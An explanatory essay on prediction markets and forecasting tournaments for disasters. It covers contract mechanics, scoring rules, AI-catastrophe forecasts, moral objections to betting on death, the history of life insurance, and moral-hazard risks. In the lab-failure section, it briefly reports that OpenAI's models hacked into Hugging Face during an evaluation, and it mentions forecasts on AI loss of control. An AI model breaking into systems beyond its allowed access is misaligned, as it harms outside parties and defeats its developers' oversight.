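# Public objection to betting on disasters, and what it means for forecasting AI catastrophes

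## What a bet on a disaster is, and what forecasting AI disasters would require

A prediction market is an exchange where people buy and sell event contracts, which pay a fixed sum, usually one dollar, if a stated event happens and nothing if it does not. Much of the trading is on sport and elections, but people also trade on wars, epidemics, wildfires and the fate of political leaders. Contracts on such events have caused public outrage since at least 2003, sometimes enough to shut a market down. Prediction markets have grown anyway. Trading on those registered with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), their US regulator, passed $25 billion in 2025, according to the CFTC's proposed rule *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026).

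The old dispute over betting on disasters now extends to AI. Governments, insurers and AI companies want to know how likely AI systems are to cause a disaster, and a betting market is one of the few ways to estimate this probability. Another is a forecasting tournament, in which people state probabilities and earn scores for accuracy, without betting against each other.

### One contract, worked through

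In early May 2026, news broke of a hantavirus outbreak on a cruise ship. Kalshi, a US prediction market, listed a contract on whether the World Health Organization (WHO) would declare the outbreak a public-health emergency of international concern during 2026. Traders put the chance at 7%, according to Scientific American's *How prediction markets could forecast the future of science*.

In money, a 7% chance corresponds to a "Yes" contract at 7 cents. The buyer collects $1 if the WHO makes the declaration, a profit of 93 cents, and otherwise loses the 7 cents. Somebody has to take the other side. That person buys "No" for 93 cents, makes 7 cents if the year ends without a declaration, and loses all 93 if there is one. The two stakes add up to the dollar that the winner collects. (The exchange also takes a fee, which the arithmetic here leaves out.)

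A price of 7 cents can be read as a probability of 7% because traders who disagree with it expect to profit by trading. A trader who thinks the true chance is 12% values a Yes contract at 12 cents, so buying it for 7 brings an expected profit of 5 cents. A trader who thinks the chance is 3% values a No contract at 97 cents and can buy it for 93. Purchases of Yes push the price up and purchases of No push it down, until nobody with money and a different opinion still wants to trade. In general, a trader who believes the probability is *p* expects to make *p* − *c* on a Yes contract at price *c*, which is zero only when *p* equals *c*.

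This theory needs some care at the low prices typical of disasters. A sceptic who buys No at 98 cents ties up that money for months to earn 2 cents. Unless the exchange pays interest, a savings account may do better, so the price of Yes can stay at 2 cents even if most people think the real chance is far smaller. A cruise line might also knowingly overpay for Yes, because the contract would pay out just when its ships were empty. The Congressional Research Service's *Prediction Markets* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, claims only that prices "may offer informational value" about probability, which seems about right.

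Buyers can sell before the outcome is known. On Polymarket, Kalshi's main rival, the price of Yes in a similar contract on a hantavirus pandemic within the year fell from 19 cents to 5 after the shock of the first reports passed. Anyone who had bought No at 81 cents could then sell it at 95 and keep the difference.

### Settlement and liquidity

Settlement is the decision, under a contract's written rules, on whether the event happened and who gets paid. *How event contracts work*, a customer guide from the brokerage Robinhood, directs readers to the threshold, data source, expiration time and any special rules that govern settlement. The hantavirus contract is easy to settle because the WHO either makes a formal declaration or does not, but most disasters have no such declaration.

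The exchanges also differ in who decides how a bet is settled. According to *Mantic Monday*, Astral Codex Ten's blog column on forecasting, a staff member decides at Kalshi, while Polymarket relies on a vote among holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA. Voters on the losing side forfeit currency. *Investors are betting big on ‘prediction markets’ Kalshi and Polymarket* (Roberts, 2025) describes a Polymarket contract on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit to the White House. He arrived in black clothes that news outlets described as a suit, but Polymarket paid the people who had bet No. A dispute over whether an AI system "caused" a blackout that killed sixty people would be more serious and harder to resolve.

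Liquidity is how much people can trade without moving the price much. Manifold's *Will a major AI lab announce that the weights ...*, a play-money question about stolen AI models, had little liquidity. An automated trader staked 78 units of Manifold's currency on No, out of the 1,000 the site offers each newcomer, and that single order moved the price from 43.3% to 39.6%. Only 36 traders had taken part. The Polymarket hantavirus contract, by comparison, had about $14 million in trades. Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything* (2026) points out that both theory and experience indicate that more bettors make prices more accurate. The price in a nearly empty market may be little more than the opinion of whoever traded last.

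### Where people trade, and where they only forecast

Kalshi is registered with the CFTC. A registered exchange may list only contracts that are not readily susceptible to manipulation, and it must police its own trading. Under the CFTC's procedure, an exchange can list a new contract without prior approval by certifying that it complies with the law, and trading can open the next business day. A disaster contract can be trading before any official has objected to it.

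Polymarket's international site runs on cryptocurrency and is outside that system. A CFTC order in 2022 barred the company from operating in the United States. Polymarket later bought a company that would let it return, so its US business and its international site should be considered separately. In January 2025, while it was still barred from the US, Polymarket listed contracts on when firefighters would contain the Los Angeles fires. Critics called these contracts "arson markets".

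Manifold works like an exchange but uses play money. Metaculus has no betting. Forecasters enter a probability, the site combines their answers into a community forecast, and each forecaster later receives a score. Nobody profits at the expense of someone who forecast differently, so Metaculus is a useful comparison for working out exactly what people object to.

A scoring rule is a formula for grading a stated probability against what happened. The Brier score, one of the simplest, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments, score 0.081 on a research leaderboard that *AI forecasting in 2026* cites.

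For a forecast of 2%, the two possible scores are:

- The event does not happen: (0.02 − 0)² = 0.0004.
- The event happens: (0.02 − 1)² = 0.9604.

Under the Brier score, the penalty for a 2% forecast is about 2,400 times as large if the disaster happens as if it does not. A single bad score does not show that 2% was wrong, because events with a 2% chance do sometimes happen. Suppose a forecaster gives 2% on a hundred questions and two of the events occur. The average score is 0.0196. Forecasting 10% each time would have averaged a worse 0.0260, but forecasting 0% each time would have averaged 0.0200. The Brier score therefore barely separates a 2% forecast from a 0% forecast, even though two of the events occurred. Logarithmic scoring rules avoid this by imposing an unlimited penalty on a 0% forecast when the event happens.

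Rare events also make it easy to build a good forecasting record. On Metaculus' *Will a major cyberattack, virus, worm, etc. that uses LLMs* (2023), 132 forecasters together put the chance of an attack using large language models before 2025 at 0.4%, and none occurred. The Brier score for that forecast would be 0.000016, which is nearly perfect, but almost anyone who entered a number near zero would have done about as well.

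### Three kinds of AI disaster

An AI catastrophe is an event in which AI systems cause deaths or losses on a very large scale. The threshold matters, and studies set it differently. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, requires AI to cause the deaths of over a tenth of humanity within five years. The survey also covers a far smaller "harm event". *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) falls between the two. It is a Delphi study, in which experts answer over several rounds, and 272 experts rated 24 risks. Metaculus hosts questions limited to AI malfunctions.

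| Source | What counts | Period | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | AI malfunction; 100 deaths or $1 billion | Before 2032 | 80% |
| Metaculus | AI malfunction; 1,000 deaths or $200 billion | Before 2032 | 40% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AI-driven event; 50 deaths or $100 billion | By 2050 | 62% |
| *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion, or comparable harm | 2025–2030 | Over 10% for each of 18 risks |
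| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Over 10% of people dead within five years | By 2050 | 1% if AI progress is slow, 5% if rapid |

These numbers are hard to reconcile. The Delphi study's threshold for deaths is 20,000 times that of the 50-death question, the loss threshold is the same, and the deadline is twenty years earlier. Its experts nonetheless gave a single risk, AI with dangerous capabilities, a 21.5% chance, as Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported. The panels may simply disagree, but the Delphi definition also counts "civilizational-scale intangible impacts", which no exchange could use to settle a contract.

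The cause of a disaster is as hard to establish as its size. Manifold's *Will there be an AI loss of control* requires more than $100 million in damage during 2026, and it settles as No if the system was working as designed or if people misused it. After a real accident, lawyers might argue over those two points for years.

An AI incident is a recorded case of harm or near-harm involving an AI system, of any size. Several public databases collect these cases, including the AI Incident Database and a monitor at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) (both listed in MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update*, 2026). The drug company Roche sponsored a forecasting question on the OECD's count for healthcare, drugs and biotechnology (Good Judgment Open, *How many total AI incidents and hazards*, 2026). The OECD had counted 59 cases from February to May 2024 and 103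 in the same months of 2025. For 2026, the crowd gave a 72.5% chance to a total of 105 to 134. A question like this is settled within months from a public chart, so forecasters quickly learn whether they are any good. However, the count measures reporting, so it can rise because journalists take more interest in hospital software, even if the harm to patients hasn't changed.

A lab failure is a serious breakdown at an AI developer, such as the theft of model weights, a broken safety commitment or a dangerous release. (Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model; whoever has them can run it.) In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked into Hugging Face, a repository of AI technology, during an evaluation (Fatimah 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). Metaculus then ran a scored question, *Will it be confirmed before 2027 that the "swarm" ...*,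 on whether the AI agents involved had taken any OpenAI weights. Fourteen forecasters put the probability of confirmation at 7%.

The play-money question on stolen weights stood much higher, at 41%. It covers four companies and any new cyberattack before 2027, so the two figures don't conflict. Manifold resolves the question as Yes only if Meta AI, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic discloses an attack and believes that the thieves got the weights of a proprietary model. A theft that the company never notices, or notices and keeps quiet about, resolves as No. The 41% is therefore a forecast of both a theft and the company's decision to disclose it.

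### Who would use the answers

Governments have to decide whether to demand tests, hold back a release or prepare for an emergency. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute survey gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict an AI system's initial public release on safety grounds by 2030. For such decisions, two estimates of a risk, one with the measure in place and one without, are more useful than a single probability. The Delphi panel made both kinds of estimate, and the number of risks it put above 10% fell from 18 to five with pragmatic mitigations.

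Insurers need a probability to set a premium. Before expenses and profit, cover for a $1 billion loss costs $10 million a year if the yearly chance is 1% and $30 million if it is 3%, so mistaking 1% for 3% triples the premium. Laboratories could use forecasts of the theft of model weights to decide how much to spend on security, or whether to delay a model. The public can also use forecasts, at least to check its own impressions. Members of the public gave the 50-death event a 35% chance by 2050, while experts gave it 62%.

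### Cancelled markets, and four views of them

The disputes go back more than two decades:

- 2003: The Pentagon cancels the Policy Analysis Market, a planned exchange for forecasts about the Middle East, after senators denounce it as betting on terrorism.
- 2012: The CFTC blocks political contracts at the exchange Nadex. It relies on the Special Rule, a 2010 provision that lets it bar event contracts on terrorism, assassination, war, gaming or unlawful acts if they are contrary to the public interest.
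- 2022: A CFTC order bars Polymarket from the United States, as Roberts recounts.
- 2023: The CFTC blocks Kalshi's election contracts. Kalshi sues, and wins in September 2024.
- 2026: Amid disputes over contracts on war and leaders' deaths, Polymarket removes a market on nuclear detonation within hours, after close to $1 million of trading, according to 404 Media's *Polymarket Pulls Bet on Nuclear Detonation in 2026*.

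On 4 December 2026 the CFTC approved a final rule on contracts that fall under the Special Rule, as Newsroom America's *CFTC Approves Final Rule on Event Contracts Involving Enumerated Activities* (2026) reported. The agency will have a 90-day process for reviewing these contracts, according to EconoTimes' *CFTC Establishes 90-Day Review Process for Certain Event Contracts* (2026).

These episodes involve four views, and some people hold more than one. Many critics believe that betting on other people's deaths is wrong even if the bet harms nobody. Others fear that a bettor might cause the disaster, or reveal a secret by trading on it. Defenders of disaster markets reply that people can learn from the prices about dangers that officials and experts miss, and that these warnings are worth the discomfort. Some researchers want to get forecasts from tournaments, expert panels or markets closed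 to the public instead of from open betting.

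## The view that profiting from death is wrong, and how life insurance escaped the charge

In 1765, eight hundred German refugees were on the outskirts of London without food or shelter. Speculators at Lloyd's, the coffeehouse where the city's marine insurers did business, bet on how many of them would die within a week. In *What Money Can't Buy*, the political philosopher Michael Sandel (2012) uses this episode to challenge the view that a bet is acceptable as long as it harms nobody. He expects most people to be appalled, even though the gamblers had not caused the refugees' plight, the refugees presumably never heard of the bets, and both parties to each bet made it willingly.

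People who share that reaction think it is wrong to take a stake in strangers' deaths for money or amusement, whatever the consequences, so they need not believe the bets will lead to murder. They also think that a society becomes coarser when it opens exchanges for such bets. Accurate prices might be useful, but these critics would still consider the bets indecent.

### Repugnance as a constraint

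Economists call this kind of disapproval repugnance. *Repugnance as a Constraint on Markets* (Roth, 2007) applies the word to transactions that willing buyers and sellers would make if other people did not object. For example, Californians voted 60% to 40% in 1998 to stop restaurants from serving horsemeat. The law does little to protect horses, since Californians may still kill them and sell the meat as pet food. Most voters objected to other people eating horsemeat, and the law forbids only human consumption.

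Alvin Roth, who helped design exchanges for donated kidneys, argues that such feelings limit markets as much as technology does and are hard to predict. Lending at interest was once widely considered repugnant and mostly no longer is, while indentured labour was once accepted and is now considered repugnant. Critics furiously denounced the Pentagon's planned market on terrorism when other prediction markets, including some on current events, were thriving.

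Roth does find one regularity, that adding money can make an acceptable exchange repugnant. The law forbids buying a kidney, but transplant doctors have accepted swaps between two patients whose willing donors don't match them. Forecasting may follow the same pattern. Metaculus asks about AI malfunctions that kill a hundred or a thousand people, whereas the markets that politicians and regulators have cancelled took real money or planned to.

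Roth treats the disapproval as a fact that market designers have to work around. None of this shows that the disapproval is justified. People who think it is have to argue for it, and they give several different reasons.

### Hoping for harm, enjoying it and putting a price on it

One complaint is that bettors end up hoping for the harm. Someone who bought Yes on the hantavirus contract had a reason to want an emergency. In *What's Wrong with Betting on Death and Destruction?*, the philosopher Kenneth Boyd (2026) discusses this complaint, which Senator Chris Murphy had made about contracts on Iran's leader and on nuclear weapons. Boyd points out that a person who follows the climate data can bet on a bad hurricane season because they expect one, without wanting one. A fan who bets on the home team doesn't want the other team's supporters to be miserable, though they will be. But this defense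 is weaker when the event and the suffering are harder to separate, since nobody can hope for a nuclear strike and treat the deaths as a side effect.

Real bettors seem to vary in how they feel about winning. *Catastrophe markets*, an essay by the historian Pietruska, quotes comments that users left under Polymarket's contracts on the Los Angeles fires. One user was delighted by the easy money, while another wrote, "I hope I do lose." For each person with a reason to hope for the fire, someone else has an equal stake against it. That balance would not satisfy Sandel, who worries about what a bet does to the bettor's character.

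Kalshi tries to meet the complaint through its settlement rules. If a leader leaves office solely because of death, the exchange pays traders at the last price before the death, according to 404 Media's *With Iran War, Kalshi and Polymarket Bet*. Traders therefore don't profit from the final jump to a dollar, but someone who bought at 20 cents before the price rose to 60 as bombs fell would still make 40 cents.

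A different complaint is that betting turns victims into entertainment. Sandel's example is the death pool, a game in which players predict which celebrities will die during the year. On one popular site, Stiffs.com, players paid $15 to enter and the winner took $3,000. Sandel grants that there are graver moral problems, but sees in death pools "an unwholesome mix of frivolity and obsession". 404 Media made the same complaint about betting on the Iran war, objecting that people could bet on Iran's next missile targets in the same app as a basketball game.

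This complaint covers people who bet against a disaster as well as those who bet on it. It applies much less to a shipping insurer who checks the price of a war contract before setting a premium. Disaster films also turn deaths into entertainment, so anyone making the complaint has to explain what a bet adds. Sandel's account suggests an answer, since players of death pools spend their time studying the health of particular people whose deaths would win them the game.

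The oldest complaint is that such bets put a price on human life. Sandel quotes an eighteenth-century French jurist who wrote, "A human life cannot be the object of commerce." Taken literally, this misdescribes an event contract. The hantavirus contract cost 7 cents because traders thought an emergency was unlikely, and it would have cost the same however much anyone valued the passengers' lives.

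Boyd takes a better version of the objection from Immanuel Kant, which is that bettors treat other people's lives as a means of making money and fail to respect their dignity. This would explain why Boyd also finds a bet against nuclear war unsavoury, even though the bettor wants peace. He sees that the principle might also rule out every bet on a basketball game, because those bets use people to make money too. So he rests his objection on callousness, which he thinks is much worse when lives are at stake, and he wants the exchanges to remove their contracts on hurricanes, earthquakes, pandemics and measles cases.

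That conclusion seems too strong. Callousness is a fault of individual bettors, and an epidemiologist who buys No because the public is panicking need not be callous. To justify removing the whole contract, Boyd would need to show that the contract itself makes people callous, or that offering it insults the victims regardless of who trades.

### What people blame in experiments

Psychologists have tested some of these explanations. In *Benefiting From Misfortune*, Inbar, Pizarro and Cushman (2012) ran four online studies in which participants read about an investor and rated how wrong and how blameworthy his action was, from 1 to 9. In the first study, a money manager bought bonds. Some participants read that the bonds would pay off only if a severe earthquake struck a certain poor country, and others read that they would pay off only if no severe earthquake struck it. The researchers chose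 an earthquake because nobody could think a financial bet had caused it.

| Study | Participants | What the investor did | Average blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97 | Bought bonds that pay if an earthquake strikes | 4.33 |
| 1 | | Bought bonds that pay if none strikes | 2.35 |
| 2 | 200 | Bet that a share price would fall | 3.68 |
| 2 | | Bet that it would rise | 2.55 |
| 3 | 116 | Bought bonds that pay if a hurricane strikes, for profit | 4.78 |
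| 3 | | Bought the same bonds to offset his firm's hurricane losses | 2.26 |
| 4 | 145 | Bought bonds that pay if an earthquake strikes | 4.58 |
| 4 | | Sold those bonds the next day | 3.35 |

Inbar and colleagues conclude that people blame the investor, Mr. Green, for acquiring a "wicked desire", because buying the bond gives him a reason to hope for the earthquake.

The later studies tested other explanations. People blamed a short seller (an investor who bets that a share price will fall) about as much when the price rose and he lost millions as when it fell, which suggests they were not simply looking for somebody to blame for a misfortune. Their answers about Mr. Green's influence on the weather did not differ between versions of the story, so a half-conscious belief that wanting a hurricane makes one likelier does not seem to explain the blame either. In the fourth study, people thought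 badly of the character of the man who had bought earthquake bonds, yet blamed him significantly less for selling them than for buying them.

The third study is the most relevant to insurance. When Mr. Green bought hurricane bonds only to cover losses his firm would suffer in a hurricane, participants no longer blamed him. Their average rating of how much he wanted the hurricane was 7.35 when he was speculating and 2.72 when he was protecting his firm.

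All the blame scores are below 5, the midpoint of the scale. Participants disapproved, but on average much more mildly than public outrage over disaster markets would suggest. Mr. Green was a professional at a large financial firm, and participants might judge a nurse with a $20 bet differently.

The results fit poorly with a rival explanation from the psychologist Philip Tetlock. In his model, people hold certain values sacred, such as the preservation of life, and react with outrage when somebody mixes them with money. Tetlock and the anthropologist Alan Fiske call such exchanges taboo trade-offs. An example is weighing a patient's life against a hospital's budget. If people objected to the mixing itself, betting that an earthquake won't happen should offend them as much as betting that it will. But participants in the first study blamed the man who bet against the earthquake (2.35) about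 as little as those in the second study blamed an ordinary investor who expected a share to rise (2.55).

But Tetlock's model may explain the actual scandals better. In 2003 senators denounced the Pentagon, which was organising a market and had placed no bets. Kalshi collects its fees whichever way a contract settles, so it has no obvious reason to prefer the disaster. A theory about what bettors want can't easily explain anger at whoever runs the market, and participants in the four studies never rated the people who created and sold the bonds.

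### What Americans told pollsters in 2026

In a 2026 survey by the polling firm Public First, 64% of Americans opposed betting on acts of terrorism, 57% opposed betting on the outcome of wars, and 44% opposed betting on elections, according to Blockport's *Americans Oppose Election Prediction Markets, Poll Finds*. Only 23% wanted sports contracts to be illegal. For weather contracts, 24% wanted them to be illegal and 46% wanted them to be legal, but the weather figures are hard to interpret because the category covers both tomorrow's temperature in Dallas and a deadly hurricane.

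People may object to war contracts for reasons unrelated to the dignity of the dead. Politico's *Poll* (2026), reporting the same survey, noted that it took place just weeks after prosecutors charged a US soldier with using confidential information to bet on the capture of Venezuela's president, so some of the 57% may have been thinking of cheating.

An earlier Data for Progress survey of 1,200 likely voters found 82% concerned about markets on terrorism and 78% about markets on assassination, according to Legal Sports Report's *Prediction Markets Face Uncertain Public Backing As Legal Pressure Grows*. Those figures are less striking given that 70% were also concerned about markets on elections. Voters in the survey opposed allowing bets on government actions by 59% to 28%, but the question, as worded in FiftyPlusOne's *How Americans feel about prediction markets*, covered both military strikes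 and the contents of politicians' speeches. Navigator Research's *Americans Oppose Unfair Prediction Markets Usage, Even if Few Are Following It* found less support for an outright ban on betting on government actions such as war and new laws, with 49% in favor, 28% opposed and nearly a quarter unsure.

It seems well established that most Americans in 2026 oppose contracts on war and terrorism. The polls are a poor guide to how deeply people hold this objection or whether they would still object if the product changed. Life insurance is the best historical case for judging both.

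### How life insurance became respectable

For centuries most European countries prohibited life insurance, partly because it seemed to put a market price on life and gave people a motive for murder. England allowed it, along with nearly every other kind of insurance or bet. Customers at Lloyd's took out policies on ships they did not own, hoping to collect if the ships sank. They bet on the life of the politician Robert Walpole and on whether King George II would come back alive from battle. When Louis XIV fell ill in August 1715, the English ambassador to France bet that the king would not live beyond September, and won.

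These wagers gave a bad name to the policies that breadwinners bought to protect their families. Parliament separated the two in the Life Assurance Act of 1774, also called the Gambling Act, which banned insurance on a life unless the buyer had an insurable interest in it, meaning that the buyer would suffer a real loss if the person died. A wife has such an interest in her husband's life, whereas the speculators at Lloyd's had none in the lives of the refugees.

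In the United States, acceptance took about another century. In the standard history, the sociologist Viviana Zelizer explains that as Americans moved to cities, many women and children came to depend on one man's wages, and his death could ruin them. Insurance offered a solution, but critics thought that life could not have a money value and that it was perverse to profit from the death of a loved one. According to Quinn's summary of Zelizer in *The Inversion of Morals in Markets* (2006), insurers overcame these objections by presenting insurance as rational and scientific, and by persuading people that a good death included fulfilling the duty to provide for one's family.

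Sandel adds that until the late nineteenth century the companies avoided the language of business, associated their product with religious symbols and described a policy as an unselfish gift. Even so, people rarely bought policies unless an agent approached them, and the agents carried a stigma well into the twentieth century.

Life insurance escaped the charge by moving away from gambling, both in law and in how people talked about it. It is hard to say which mattered more, and the growing need for life insurance would have helped anyway. The large prediction markets are attempting something similar. They reject US states' accusation that they are evading gambling law, as Politico reports, and Kalshi describes itself as "a stock exchange for events". Polymarket is less consistent. One of its lawyers called prediction markets a source of real-time forecasts, but Pietruska quotes the company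 telling customers to pick a market, place a bet and profit. Most of the public is unconvinced so far. In an Ipsos survey described by FiftyPlusOne, 61% of Americans said event contracts were closer to gambling and 8% said closer to investing.

### The trade in dying people's policies

The separation from gambling did not last. An ill American sold his life insurance policy to his doctor to pay for surgery, and the case reached the Supreme Court in 1911. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes acknowledged that a person who insures a stranger has "a sinister counter interest in having the life come to an end". He still upheld the sale, because life insurance had become a common way to save and people ought to be able to sell their savings. The ruling allowed people without an insurable interest to buy existing policies, though the first buyer still needed one.

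In the late 1980s and the 1990s the AIDS epidemic turned such sales into an industry. An investor might pay a dying man $50,000 for a policy worth $100,000 and take over the premiums. Leaving the premiums aside, the investor's return would be:

- 100% if the man died after one year,
- about 41% a year if he lived for two,
- about 15% a year if he lived for five.

The trade called these sales viatical settlements, after the Latin word for provisions for a journey. The sales helped people who needed money for care, and the sellers had consented. But the investor made more the sooner the seller died. When effective HIV drugs arrived in 1996, shares in one viatical company, Dignity Partners, fell from $14.50 to $1.38. Kendall Morrison, a New Yorker who regained his health, told a reporter that the investor who held his policy wrote and called to check whether he was still alive.

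Sandel contrasts this with ordinary life insurance, in which the company makes more money the longer the customer lives. Quinn says the resale market reversed the older moral logic, since money that people had set aside for the bereaved now went to the dying person and a stranger.

Quinn's study, which draws on 247 newspaper articles and interviews with ten leading figures in the trade, also shows how readily the industry's defenders changed their justifications. They defended viatical settlements as a way to give the dying compassion and dignity. When the industry turned to policies held by wealthy older people, they argued that the sellers were not in need and that the deal was moral because it was impersonal, since investor and insured would never meet. Morrison's experience gives that argument some force, because a large fund holding thousands of policies is unlikely to telephone the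 people insured.

During the 1980s, US insurers persuaded most state legislatures to let companies insure the lives of all their workers, rather than only senior executives. When Michael Rice, an assistant manager at Walmart, collapsed while helping a customer and died, Walmart collected about $300,000 from a policy on his life. His widow said that neither of them had known about the policy. Walmart said the money compensated it for the cost of training and replacing him. In 2006, Congress required employees' consent and restricted such policies to the highest-paid third of a firm's workforce.

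### Replies to the objection

The philosophers Jason Brennan and Peter Jaworski think that objections of this kind mistake a convention for a moral truth. In their view, people who think that betting on a death expresses contempt for the dead do so because their society has given such bets that meaning, and a society can change that meaning. When a convention stops people from doing something useful, they have good reason to change it.

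Zelizer's history is strong evidence that meanings can change. Within a few generations, people went from seeing a cash payment on a husband's death as a profanation to seeing it as a duty. But in Britain the product changed as well as the meaning, because Parliament had barred strangers from using it to bet on lives. Sandel could also accept that conventions change and argue that the later trade in policies shows them changing for the worse, and the fact that they changed doesn't settle whether he is right.

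Another reply is that many respectable people make a living from misfortune. *Prediction Markets and The Ethics of Betting on Bad News* (2026) borrows Brennan and Jaworski's example that meteorologists earn money by forecasting hurricanes, and nobody thinks they are wicked. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a meteorologist earns the same salary whether or not the hurricane arrives, while Yes contracts pay out only if the disaster happens. A forecaster in a tournament is somewhere in between. Someone who has given a disaster a 90% chance scores far better if it happens, and might hope for it, though only for the sake of the score.

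Undertakers are a harder case for the objectors, because they do earn more when more people die. Sandel discusses Mike Thomas, who collected bodies for the Detroit morgue at $14 each and admitted that he found himself wishing for somebody to die. Sandel distinguishes him from a viatical investor because Thomas didn't need any particular person to die. By that test, a contract on a pandemic is less objectionable than a death pool, while a contract on the death of a named leader is just as bad. Roth mentions companies that sell annuities, which pay a customer an income for life. These companies profit when a customer dies early, so they fail Sandel's test, yet annuities cause no comparable scandal.

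A bolder reply is that gamblers can help insure the victims. In June 2006, less than a year after Hurricane Katrina, gambling sites offered odds on another such disaster in New Orleans, and commentators were disgusted. *Real Arrow-Securities for All* (Hockett, 2015), by a law professor who grew up in the city, suggests using these bettors to spread the victims' risk across more people. A resident who bets that a hurricane will hit has a form of insurance. A stranger who bets against it, perhaps in another country and purely for fun, puts up the money the resident would collect. If residents do place such bets, a ban on betting for fun would also remove some of their insurance.

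Sandel himself gives usefulness some weight. He grants that viatical settlements helped dying people, and he considers death pools worse because they serve no such purpose. He objects that the usual calculation of benefits for the Pentagon's terrorism market leaves out how markets crowd out norms, because people used to trading on deaths may come to regard deaths differently. This psychological claim could be tested. The comments from Los Angeles show one hardened bettor and one uneasy one, which is too little evidence to judge it.

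### Does insurable interest explain what people accept?

Insurable interest, the obvious candidate for a single rule separating the acceptable cases from the rest, only partly fits the cases that Sandel, Roth and Pietruska describe. Inbar and colleagues' third study does support it, since people did not blame a man for collecting on a hurricane that would have cost his firm as much as he collected.

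| Who gains | From what | Do they also lose by it? | How law or society treats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A widow with a policy on her husband | His death | Yes | Accepted |
| A speculator at Lloyd's | A stranger's death | No | Banned in 1774 |
| An investor in a resold policy | The seller's death | No | Legal, often condemned |
| An employer with policies on ordinary workers | Their deaths | Somewhat | Legal, then restricted in 2006 |
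| A company selling annuities | Customers' early deaths | No | Accepted |
| A person insuring someone else's fair in the early days of rain insurance | Rain | No | Insurers later required an interest |
| A speculator in weather derivatives | Heat, cold or rain | Usually not | Legal |

The clearest exceptions are in ordinary finance. Weather derivatives pay according to measured temperature, rain or wind, whether or not anyone suffers damage, and Pietruska reports that most of that market is speculation. Somebody with no farm or bakery can buy wheat futures and gain from a drought. In 1905 the Supreme Court approved such speculation "by competent men" on the Chicago Board of Trade, but treated bets on the same prices in betting parlours as illegal gambling. Pietruska regards such distinctions as mostly a way for the wealthy to make their own practices look legitimate. Speculation also has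 an economic defence, because a farmer who wants to lock in a price needs somebody to take the other side, and there may not be enough bakers to do so.

So a contract can be acceptable without an insurable interest. The lack of one seems to matter most when the contract pays directly on a death. A wheat trader's profit may depend on a famine, but the contract mentions only a price, and few people think about the famine. It is debatable whether this indirectness makes the trade morally different or only makes the moral problem harder to notice. Participants in the second study assigned some blame to a short seller, even though short selling is legal and routine.

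The rule also has to limit the size of a bet, as well as who may place it, because a person with a real interest can still over-insure. Suppose that a WHO emergency would cost a cruise line $10 million, and that the company buys *N* contracts at 7 cents, each paying $1. If the WHO declares an emergency, the company ends up with 0.93*N* − 10,000,000 dollars. If not, it has lost 0.07*N*. The two results are equal when *N* is 10 million, at a cost of $700,000. With fewer contracts the company still prefers that there be no emergency, but with more it is better off if there is one, and its position on the excess is the same as any speculator's. Walmart's $300,000 looked bad because few people would believe that it cost so much to train a replacement for an assistant manager.

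A homeowner near the Los Angeles fires who bet on Polymarket that they would spread could have had an insurable interest, but Polymarket did not ask bettors whether they had one. An exchange could in principle check. But if it admitted only people with losses to cover, they would struggle to find anyone to take the other side of their bets and would tend to overpay for protection, so the price would be a worse forecast.

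Requiring bettors to have an insurable interest would produce odd results for AI disasters. Nearly everyone has an insurable interest in a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, so the rule would exclude almost nobody from betting on one. For a theft of model weights, it would allow bets by the laboratory, its investors and perhaps its staff, who are also the people best placed to know that a theft has happened or to let one happen.

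## The view that disaster bets put people and secrets at risk

The old fear that life insurance gave people a motive for murder is separate from the objection that profiting from death is wrong. Someone who sees nothing indecent in a bet on a stranger's death can still oppose it because the bettor might commit murder to win it.

Critics of disaster markets describe three dangers. A bettor might cause the disaster, or let it happen, to collect. Someone who knows a secret might reveal it by trading on it. Bettors might also pressure whoever decides or reports the outcome. When the CFTC proposed new rules in June 2026 for contracts on terrorism, assassination and war, it cited "extraordinary information leakage risks, and perverse incentive effects", as Oyer reported in *Insider bets on Venezuela and other military action* (2026).

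### Paying someone to cause harm

Moral hazard is the incentive to cause or tolerate a harm because one is paid when it occurs. Suppose a Yes contract that pays $1 if an attack occurs trades at 2 cents. A would-be attacker spends $1,000 on 50,000 of these contracts, carries out the attack and collects $50,000, a profit of $49,000.

All of that profit comes from the people who took the other side. They have to put up 98 cents a contract, or $49,000 in total, for the chance to share $1,000 if nothing happens. In a small market few people will do that at 2 cents, and the buyer has to offer more to attract the rest. In this invented example, sellers offer 5,000 contracts at each price:

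| Price | Contracts bought | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2 cents | 5,000 | $100 |
| 5 cents | 5,000 | $250 |
| 10 cents | 5,000 | $500 |
| 20 cents | 750 | $150 |
| Total | 15,750 | $1,000 |

The attacker now wins $14,750 on the same $1,000, less than a third as much. The attacker has also pushed the price from 2 cents to 20, which other people may notice.

Most real markets are thinly traded. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) covers 435,672 settled markets, and the median market attracted only $5,817 in total trading. But markets on military and defence topics averaged about $840,000 each, and people traded $529 million on the timing of the 2026 airstrikes on Iran, according to Gambling and the Law, a law professor's website. Thin trading therefore offers little protection on the contracts that worry people most.

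An exchange can also cap positions, as the Pentagon planned to do in its Policy Analysis Market. At low prices, it matters a good deal whether the cap applies to the amount staked or the number of contracts. A $1,000 limit on the stake would not affect the attacker, but a limit of 1,000 contracts would cut the profit to $980 at a price of 2 cents per contract. Either limit works only if the exchange can stop one person from using many accounts. A commentator quoted in ForkLog pointed out that anyone can buy an account that has already passed an identity check.

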